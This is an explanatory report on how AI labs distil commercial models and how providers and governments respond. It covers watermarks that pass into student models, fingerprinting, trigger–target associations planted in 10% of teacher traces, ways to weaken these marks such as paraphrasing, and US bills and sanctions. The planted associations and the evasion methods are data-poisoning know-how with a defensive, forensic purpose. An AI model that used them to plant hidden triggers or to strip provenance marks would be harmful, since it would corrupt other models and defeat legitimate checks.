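That last result would be hard to repeat with a leading commercial model. The rewriter, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion parameters, roughly 17 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter teacher. Anthropic has no model that much larger than its best one to correct the best model's answers, and it would have to pay for a second model to process every trace.

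Paraphrasing the rewritten traces made them even worse for training, and so did a method that gives more weight to the most informative steps. The defence therefore held up better against attempts to get around it than antidistillation sampling did. However, Ma and colleagues tested only SFT, and reinforcement learning might undo some of the damage here too.

Showing summaries in place of full reasoning, as providers already do, did little to prevent distillation in one experiment. Javaheri and colleagues trained students on reasoning that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries and final answers, including those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as those trained on the full traces. Again, the students were small and the tasks were mathematical.

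Javaheri and colleagues think this problem affects any defence that changes one response at a time. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all of its steps, and a student model learns from the same steps, so leaving some out harms both. They think it is more promising to look for groups of related requests, as Anthropic does when it links accounts.

### How a watermark passes into a student

A provider that can't stop distillation may still want to prove that it happened. Account logs can show that a laboratory collected responses but not that it trained on them. A statistical watermark could provide evidence of the training.

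In a common watermarking design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list", a random selection of the vocabulary that changes at every position. The teacher model raises the scores of green tokens, so they appear more often than they would by chance. A reader sees nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student picks up a faint version of this preference, even if nobody intended it to. If the teacher's key favours "flowed" over "ran" after "the river", a student trained on enough of the teacher's text will slightly favour "flowed" too. The researchers call text that leaves such a trace "radioactive", a term coined in earlier work for images that mark the models trained on them.

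To test a model, the provider scores $N$ of its tokens and counts the green ones, $S$. If the green list covers a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary and the model never learned from watermarked text, the count follows a binomial distribution. The p-value is the probability of getting at least $S$ green tokens by chance:

$$p = \Pr(X \ge S), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(N, \gamma)$$

Sander and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.25$ and scored 225,000 tokens when they had the student's weights. A model not trained on watermarked text should produce about 56,250 green tokens. A count of about 57,130, or 25.4% instead of 25%, would give a p-value of 0.00001. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the same preference would amount to four extra green tokens, too few to distinguish from chance.

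Researchers had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, then trained a student model, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama, on mixtures of watermarked and normal text. The results depended on the share of watermarked text, on access to the student's weights, and on whether the provider had kept the exact responses used to train the student.

| Provider's access to the student | Provider has the training responses | Watermarked share | p-value |
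|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | Below $10^{-30}$ |
| Requests only | Yes | 1% | Below $10^{-10}$ |
| Weights | No | 5% | Below $10^{-5}$ |
| Requests only | No | 10% | Below $10^{-5}$ |

Without the weights, the test took around 10,000 requests, which a company like Anthropic can afford. The watermark also did little harm to the student, whose average score over four tests was 15.7 when trained only on watermarked data and 15.8 when trained on none of it.

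Detection can work even when the student was trained on only a small fraction of the responses in the provider's records. In one experiment that used the student's weights, that fraction was 0.1%, and the average p-value was still close to $10^{-6}$. This would help a provider whose logs mix a laboratory's requests with those of a reseller's other customers.

The calculation is valid only if each observation is new, because a phrase repeated 100 times doesn't provide 100 independent pieces of evidence. When Sander and colleagues left in repeated phrases and phrases copied from the prompt, models not trained on watermarked text got an average p-value below $10^{-30}$ in the test that used only requests. A provider relying on that result would have accused an innocent developer with apparent certainty. After they removed the repeats, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

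Further training weakens the trace: a second round of fine-tuning, on human-written text, raised the p-value from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still very strong evidence. The provider also has to test the kind of text the student learned from. For a student trained on watermarked English, the p-value rose from below $10^{-50}$ to about 0.01 when the test used the least favourable language. A provider that doesn't know what the laboratory collected can test several kinds of text and combine the results.

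### Fingerprints in mathematics and code

Watermarks work less well where the teacher has little choice of words. After "17 × 20 =", only "340" is correct. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, the watermark multiplied the weight of each green token by about 20. If green tokens would normally appear 25% of the time, this raises their share to 87%. But if "340" isn't green and has a probability of 99.9%, green tokens still appear only 2% of the time. A stronger watermark would start to produce wrong answers.

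Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, tried to get more evidence from a smaller change. Like Savani and colleagues, they use a proxy, but they favour tokens that would make a student more likely to produce green tokens later. The teacher's score for token $t$ changes in proportion to

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\big(\mathbb{1}[t\in S] - L\big), \qquad L = \sum_{v\in S} q_v$$

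Here $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for the token, $S$ is now the green list, $\mathbb{1}[t \in S]$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for others, and $L$ is the total probability of the green tokens. If $L$ is 0.6, a green token with probability 0.5 gets a boost of 0.2, while one with probability 0.001 gets only 0.0004. An ordinary watermark would boost all green tokens equally, including those that make no sense in the sentence.

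To test a student, they average the probability that it gives to green tokens over $n$ different contexts. If this average is $g$, the p-value is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, an average of 0.52 gives a p-value of $10^{-5}$ after about 14,400 contexts. An average of 0.51 needs about 57,600 contexts to reach the same p-value, so a trace half as strong takes four times as much data.

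Xu and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, conversation and short programs, with students of about 3 billion parameters. The method beat the ordinary watermark in all three. In mathematics, for example, it lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy.

A p-value of 0.01 is still weak grounds for an accusation. If a provider tested 50 innocent models at that threshold, it could have up to a 39% chance of flagging at least one. Stronger settings give better evidence but make the answers less accurate. In an experiment that mixed fingerprinted and normal responses, the teacher solved only 52% of the mathematics problems, while Ma and colleagues measured 88.76% for the same model without a mark.

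That experiment is relevant because a provider would probably mark only responses to accounts it suspects, to spare other customers. The evidence weakened as the share of marked responses fell, and at low shares neither the new fingerprint nor the ordinary watermark worked well. A laboratory that collected outputs from several teacher models or bought transcripts from ordinary customers would dilute the mark in the same way.

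### Planted associations

Ma and colleagues also tried a mark based on meaning instead of word counts. Their rewriting model inserted an invented association between a trigger and a target into 10% of the teacher's traces. The provider later gives a suspected student the trigger and checks whether it responds with the target. The table shows how often this happened in 100 trials with 5 or 20 test questions.

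| Student | Detected, 5 questions | Detected, 20 questions | False alarms, 5 / 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 0% / 2% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55% | 99% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 98% | 100% | 0% / 0% |

This takes far fewer requests than counting green tokens. An ordinary watermark left no detectable trace in either Llama student in the same comparison, but 20 questions are too few to test it fairly. The false-alarm column is essential because an older method based on synonyms detected almost every distilled student, but in at least 76% of trials it also flagged models that had never been trained on marked text.

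The low false-alarm rates are encouraging but less conclusive than they look, because the trials repeated the test with different questions on the same few undistilled models. They don't show how often the test would flag an unrelated model from another developer, the error that matters most in an accusation.

Ma and colleagues could still detect the mark after filtering the traces, paraphrasing them or using a training method designed to remove watermarks. All three countermeasures also made the students less accurate. The researchers assumed that the distiller didn't know what the mark was, and a distiller that found out could look for it.

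### How a multi-stage pipeline affects the marks

Paraphrasing can weaken an ordinary watermark more than a planted association, because it replaces the exact words that carry the watermark. A pipeline that rewrites every trace with an open model may remove most of the watermark before training begins. But if a laboratory uses Claude to clean Claude's traces, as Zhipu allegedly did, the cleaned text would carry a new watermark if Claude's outputs were watermarked.

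Neither kind of mark helps when the teacher only grades answers, because the student may then train on none of its words.

A positive test also doesn't show how the text reached the student. The laboratory might have collected it through false accounts, bought it from a reseller or found it on the web. A provider could narrow this down by using a different key for each group of accounts, but each extra key requires another test, which adds another chance of a false alarm.

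### Testing a model that carries no mark

Most disputes concern responses that a provider sent without a known watermark. Researchers have proposed several tests for distillation after the fact, which compare a suspected student with its alleged teacher and with unrelated models.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with models that process images as well as text, uses the teacher as a judge of familiarity. The suspected student and several reference models answer the same questions, and the teacher calculates how natural it finds each answer. For question $i$, the test takes the difference

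$$d_i = s_T(\text{suspect's answer}) - s_T(\text{reference models' answers})$$

where $s_T$ is the teacher's average score for the tokens. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain. A student should sound more natural to its own teacher than unrelated models do.

The main danger is that two models can resemble each other without distillation, for example because they were trained on similar web data. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that with about 200 prompts, even a negligible resemblance can be statistically significant for a model that was never distilled. Its method therefore flags a model only if the resemblance exceeds a preset threshold and two separate sets of prompts identify the same teacher.

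The same work tests its method for identifying a student model's teacher on students whose teacher is already known. With five candidates, the correct teacher would rank first on about 40 of 200 prompts by chance. The probability of it ranking first on 60 or more by chance would be less than one in a thousand.

*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, fine-tunes some models on a teacher's reasoning traces and others independently, then measures how closely each one follows the teacher's traces. To test a suspect model, it calculates how much better the suspect's score on each trace fits the distilled group than the independent one, then adds up the results. The method allows the false-positive rate to be set in advance, and the two groups separated completely.

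That separation is promising, but the researchers measured it on models they had made themselves. A commercial model goes through many more stages of training, and its developer may have trained it on the outputs of an open model that was itself trained on Claude's outputs. The false-positive rate would not mean much in a real dispute unless the independent group included such models.

All of these tests are stronger with the teacher's records. Sander and colleagues found that without a watermark, existing methods worked only if the investigator had the student's weights and knew exactly what text it was trained on. Anthropic may have both for GLM-5.3, which is why the test proposed earlier compares responses Zhipu allegedly collected with fresh ones. Outsiders usually have only the student's weights. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) tests a method that uses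 those weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data. However, many of its experiments are on image classifiers, which are much simpler than a chatbot.

### Why a model that calls itself Claude proves little

People often suspect distillation because a model gives the wrong name, as Kimi K3 did when it called itself Claude. The name is easy to check, but it is weak evidence.

As in K3's case, the model may have learned the name from web pages, or the answer may have come from Claude itself. The first explanation is more likely if the developer gave the model few examples of its own name. Hidden instructions that the service adds can also change the answer.

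A model's use of Claude's name can be weak evidence that it was distilled from Claude. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of models distilled from Claude sometimes use its name, and so do 20% of models that only picked up Claude's text from the web. An investigator who starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a model was distilled would triple them to 3 to 4 after seeing the name, so it would still be slightly more likely that the model was not distilled. A watermark with a p-value of $10^{-5}$ would be much stronger evidence.

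A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been distilled from another. Zephyr's developers removed unwanted stock phrases from their training data in 2023, and a distiller could remove a teacher's name just as easily. A wrong name may therefore be better evidence of careless data cleaning than of distillation. Counting wrong names over thousands of answers, and comparing the rate with that of similar models from the same period, would be more informative than a screenshot.

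### What providers are known to use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all summarise their models' reasoning. Libon and colleagues also cite an outside developer who analysed Claude Code's leaked source code and found that Anthropic's API silently added made-up tool definitions to some sessions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. The code shows that Anthropic built this feature, but not how often it ran or whether it harmed any student model.

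Google has not explained how its real-time defences against student models work. They could involve something like antidistillation sampling, or just shorter answers. None of the papers above on antidistillation sampling, harmful rewriting or watermarks reports that a commercial provider uses its method against distillation.

This makes Scott Bessent's remark about "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones hard to interpret. The authorities would have needed two things to find a statistical watermark of the kind Sander and colleagues studied: a provider that had marked its responses before the laboratory collected them, and that provider's secret key. A provider that starts marking its responses now could use the mark to test future models, but not those trained on its earlier, unmarked text.

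## What governments and the law can do

A provider can close accounts and change its outputs, but it can't prosecute anyone or freeze a laboratory's assets. In 2026 US officials repeatedly threatened to punish Chinese laboratories for distillation, but they do not appear to have done so by the end of November.

### Is distillation illegal?

Distillation is not illegal in itself (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). A company that objects to it has to rely on laws written for other purposes.

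The obvious legal claim is breach of contract, because the laboratories allegedly broke the providers' terms. But to win damages, a provider would have to identify the customer, prove the breach and quantify its losses. It would then probably need a Chinese court's help to collect from a company in China. A contract also binds only the parties who agreed to it. If a reseller opened the account, the laboratory using it can argue that it never accepted the terms. A laboratory that bought old transcripts has an even stronger argument.

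Copyright is a weak basis for a claim against distillers. US law protects only works with a human author, which excludes text that Claude writes by itself. American AI companies also argue that training on copyrighted books is fair use, and a lab that trained on Claude's responses could make the same argument. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that Washington can't call training on copyrighted books fair use while calling training on Claude's responses a "malicious attack".

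Trade-secret law is more promising. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal statute, protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It prohibits obtaining a secret through misrepresentation but allows reverse engineering (working out a secret by studying a product). Claude's ordinary answers are hard to call secret, since Anthropic sells them to the public. Claude's encrypted reasoning is a better candidate for protection, and a laboratory that extracted it through false accounts arguably used misrepresentation. The laboratory could reply that querying Claude and studying its responses is reverse engineering.

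Toner told senators that distillation could "potentially" count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. She referred them to Hrdy's law review article *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* (2025) for the legal questions, which remain unsettled.

Fraud is the clearest offence, because someone who pays with a stolen card or uses a stolen API key commits a crime whatever they do with the responses. The difficulty is arresting the offender. Toner mentioned Linwei Ding, who in January became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, for taking confidential information from Google while he worked there. US authorities could arrest Ding because he lived in California, but they can't arrest an engineer who runs an account pool from Beijing.

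Experts disagree about whether the United States needs new laws. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, considers the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the main federal hacking law probably too weak to stop coordinated campaigns. But Fedasiuk (2026) says in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Washington already has the legal powers it needs. The two positions are partly compatible, because a criminal case needs a defendant whom the court can reach, whereas the president can impose sanctions without a trial. Existing law may therefore be too weak to convict a Chinese laboratory but strong enough to cut it off from American business partners.

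### A House report, a Senate hearing and a White House memorandum

In mid-April a House committee published an investigation of how China obtains chips and AI. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* attributes it to the Foreign Affairs Committee. But a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, credits what appears to be the same document to the Select Committee on China.

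The committee examined the reseller market and found that developers had copied and modified two public relay programs about 11,000 times on GitHub. It said operators who build on such code serve customers including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two leading universities. On Taobao, the top listings for resold access showed 50,000 transactions. These figures confirm that the trade is large and open but don't show how many buyers wanted training data.

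The report recommended that the government treat model extraction as industrial espionage, refer cases to the Justice Department and consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. American exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on this Commerce Department list. The report also asked Congress to raise civil and criminal penalties, arguing that offenders treat the current ones as a cost of doing business.

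Higher penalties do little to deter distillation if offenders don't expect to pay them. If distillation saves a laboratory $20 million and the laboratory sees a 2% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to make distillation unprofitable on average. If the chance rose to 20%, that threshold would fall to $100 million. For laboratories in China, the low chance of punishment is a bigger problem than the size of the penalty.

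The Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony on 22 April but issued no orders. Toner warned that some measures against distillation could backfire by blocking legitimate customers or drawing attention away from other threats, such as hackers who steal a model's weights. She recommended sharing threat intelligence and taking other steps that help against several threats at once.

The next day the White House released a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios. It said the government had information that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with AI companies (including who is involved and what tactics they use), helping the companies coordinate, and developing best practices with them.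 Its only commitment on punishment is to "explore a range of measures".

Within a day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory that gave some of the promised advice, but companies don't have to follow it.

### What the House bill would do

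The most detailed proposal is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. As introduced, it would require the government to:

1. determine within 180 days which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied the accounts for them;
2. publish the attackers' names on a State Department website;
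3. report to Congress and publish advice for companies within 210 days;
4. vote, also within 210 days, on whether to add entities it has identified to the Entity List.

The bill would also let the president block these entities' property, but wouldn't require it. Just Security sees this discretion as an advantage, because a threat that the president can withdraw gives a laboratory a reason to stop. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says it would close a loophole that lets China get around chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own.

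The bill defines an attack as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another model, where the querying gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid such training. The table applies this definition to some of the cases described earlier.

| Case | Would the bill as introduced cover it? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory collects reasoning through false accounts | Yes |
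| A foreign reseller knowingly gives customers in Beijing access to Claude | Yes |
| A foreign reseller serves a Chinese laboratory's Singapore subsidiary, which only an ownership rule excludes | Doubtful, because the definition of a reseller refers to location restrictions |
| A laboratory buys old transcripts from a data vendor | Doubtful, because the laboratory did no querying |
| A European start-up openly trains a rival model on responses it paid for, against the provider's terms | Yes |
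| An American start-up does the same | No, because the sanctions apply only to foreign entities |

The wording is therefore too narrow in some places, where it may miss the purchases Anthropic attributes to SenseTime, and too broad in others, where it could put a small European company on a list of attackers. The government could infer a customer's purpose from signs such as volume, timing and coordinated accounts. Anthropic used much the same signs in February, and they have the same weaknesses here.

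The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0 on 22 April, so a later version may differ. The Lobby News lists that vote as the bill's latest action. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November.

Supporters had hoped to attach the House bill to the annual defence bill. But the measures that congressional leaders had cleared for that package by 3 December were three bills about chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. If the House bill doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

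Two other bills are more modest and would not punish laboratories. The Schiff–Banks bill would protect AI companies that share information about threats. A bipartisan proposal from October would direct NIST to develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Neither appears to have become law by the end of November.

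### Threats of sanctions since July

After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese intellectual-property theft. On 23 July he wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to such theft. Almost three months later, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. There also appears to be no public record of a prosecution or lawsuit against a laboratory for distillation.

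Zhipu's case raises doubts about how much adding a company to the Entity List would achieve. Zhipu is already on the list, according to a 20 November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China. If Anthropic's account is right, the listing did not stop Zhipu from sending Claude millions of requests in June and July. A listing makes it harder to buy American goods and technology legally, but Anthropic had already barred Zhipu, which allegedly used false accounts to gain access.

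The two committees recommended that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction". They wrote that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Their evidence includes the September advisory and classified briefings, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is independent of the AI companies' own claims. The committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor for documents about why American companies adopt Chinese models.

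The Commerce Department took two binding steps on chips in November 2026. On the 16th it issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The rule could still affect distillation, because a laboratory needs computing power to train on the responses it has collected.

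Commerce can also restrict access to a model quickly. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, it sent Anthropic an unpublished letter on 12 June that required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. The order was not a response to distillation, but it shows that such a measure can shut out honest customers almost everywhere.

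Current export law is much looser than Anthropic's own rules. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to China's military. In June, OpenAI voluntarily suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

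### Could the government shut down resellers?

Feldman and two co-authors argue in Lawfare that the United States already has the tools to act against resellers. The table compares some tools that are available or under discussion. The last column is an assessment based on how the reseller market works.

| Tool | Whom it could reach | How the reseller could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution for using stolen cards or API keys | Account suppliers in the United States or in countries that would extradite them | Buy accounts from suppliers elsewhere |
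| Sanctions that block property | Resellers with assets in the United States or dealings with Americans | Trade under a new name and take payment in yuan |
| Removal of relay software from GitHub | Developers who publish the software | Use one of the thousands of existing copies |
| Compulsory identity checks on customers | Anyone who opens an account with a provider or legitimate intermediary | Borrow or buy an identity |

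Closures do little harm to a business that can reopen within hours. The House bill allows 180 days for its first assessment. If the government closed a reseller after every 180 days of operation and it took a day to reopen, customers would lose access about 0.6% of the time (1 day in 181). Closing it after every seven days of operation would raise that to 12.5% (1 day in 8). Repeated closures would also drive away customers who had paid in advance and lost their balance. But no sanctions process could act every week against businesses that change their names.

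Account merchants are a better target than reseller websites, because thousands of verified identities take longer to replace than a website. Many merchants also need foreign payment cards and identity documents, so part of their business is outside China, where American investigators can get help from other governments.

The laboratories themselves have the most to lose from sanctions. Moonshot, for example, can't keep changing its name to evade them, and it reportedly plans to list its shares. Sanctions that barred Americans from dealing with it could deter investors as well as suppliers. Just Security suggests starting with the Entity List and moving to harsher sanctions only if the campaigns continue, with further measures against the proxy operators. This approach depends on reliably identifying who is behind the campaigns, and the public evidence still comes mostly from the companies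 that want the sanctions.

The Atlantic Council compares pursuing one company at a time to "whack-a-mole". It wants rules that cover the whole market, including a duty to disclose who really owns each business in the supply chain. Such a duty would give routing services a reason to investigate their customers. But it would work only on businesses that obey the law, and most transfer stations already ignore China's registration rules.

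Regulators could spare ordinary customers from checks by requiring them only above a certain volume of requests. But this threshold would miss campaigns like Moonshot's alleged relay, which spread its requests thinly over many accounts.

### China's response

When the US Commerce Department raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. According to a US official cited by Reuters, they said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The offer means little while it is unsettled whether collecting a model's outputs is theft. China could more easily act against the use of stolen cards and false identities, because that doesn't depend on the answer.

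Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that, after the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened to take countermeasures if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to "contain" Chinese developers.

According to the House committees, the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. That could hurt American companies that depend on new versions of Qwen or Kimi, although they could keep using versions they have already downloaded.

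China also has an economic reason to defend distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Beijing encourages the technique to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The documents also describe researchers using American models to produce training data. They show that the practice is common, but most of it may not involve account pools or hidden reasoning.

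### The risk to open models and ordinary research

Critics of the House bill mostly accept that the government should act against fraud, but they object to letting a breach of a provider's terms alone trigger federal sanctions. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the objections, points out that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies and can change at any time. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore change what counts as an attack by revising its terms.

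Researchers have particular reason to worry about the bill. Companies largely tolerate academic distillation, but the bill exempts only work that the terms of service allow or the model's owner has authorised. A German university that distilled a commercial model without permission to study defences could fall outside the exemption. The US government would probably never pursue such a case, but the university's lawyers might still advise against the work.

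The critics propose that the law apply only when there is both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and that it explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. This would exclude the German university and the European start-up while still covering the campaigns Anthropic describes. It would not clearly cover a laboratory that only buys transcripts, so Congress would need a separate rule for those sales.

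They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for every name on the attackers list, because officials might otherwise rely on AI companies' claims without checking them. The bill as introduced requires no such summary and bars the State Department from publishing a provider's confidential information without permission. A company could therefore be listed without seeing the evidence against it.

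Fedasiuk opposes a general ban on distillation for different reasons. He argues that it would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn responses into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading companies and harm every other developer. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own model.

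Sanctions on a laboratory could also affect Americans who had no part in distillation. Just Security warns that sanctions would disrupt payments and hosting, and would raise hard questions for US companies whose products run on Chinese open models. It recommends licences and transition periods to limit the damage. Without them, a start-up that built its product on Kimi might have to work out immediately whether it could legally keep using the model.
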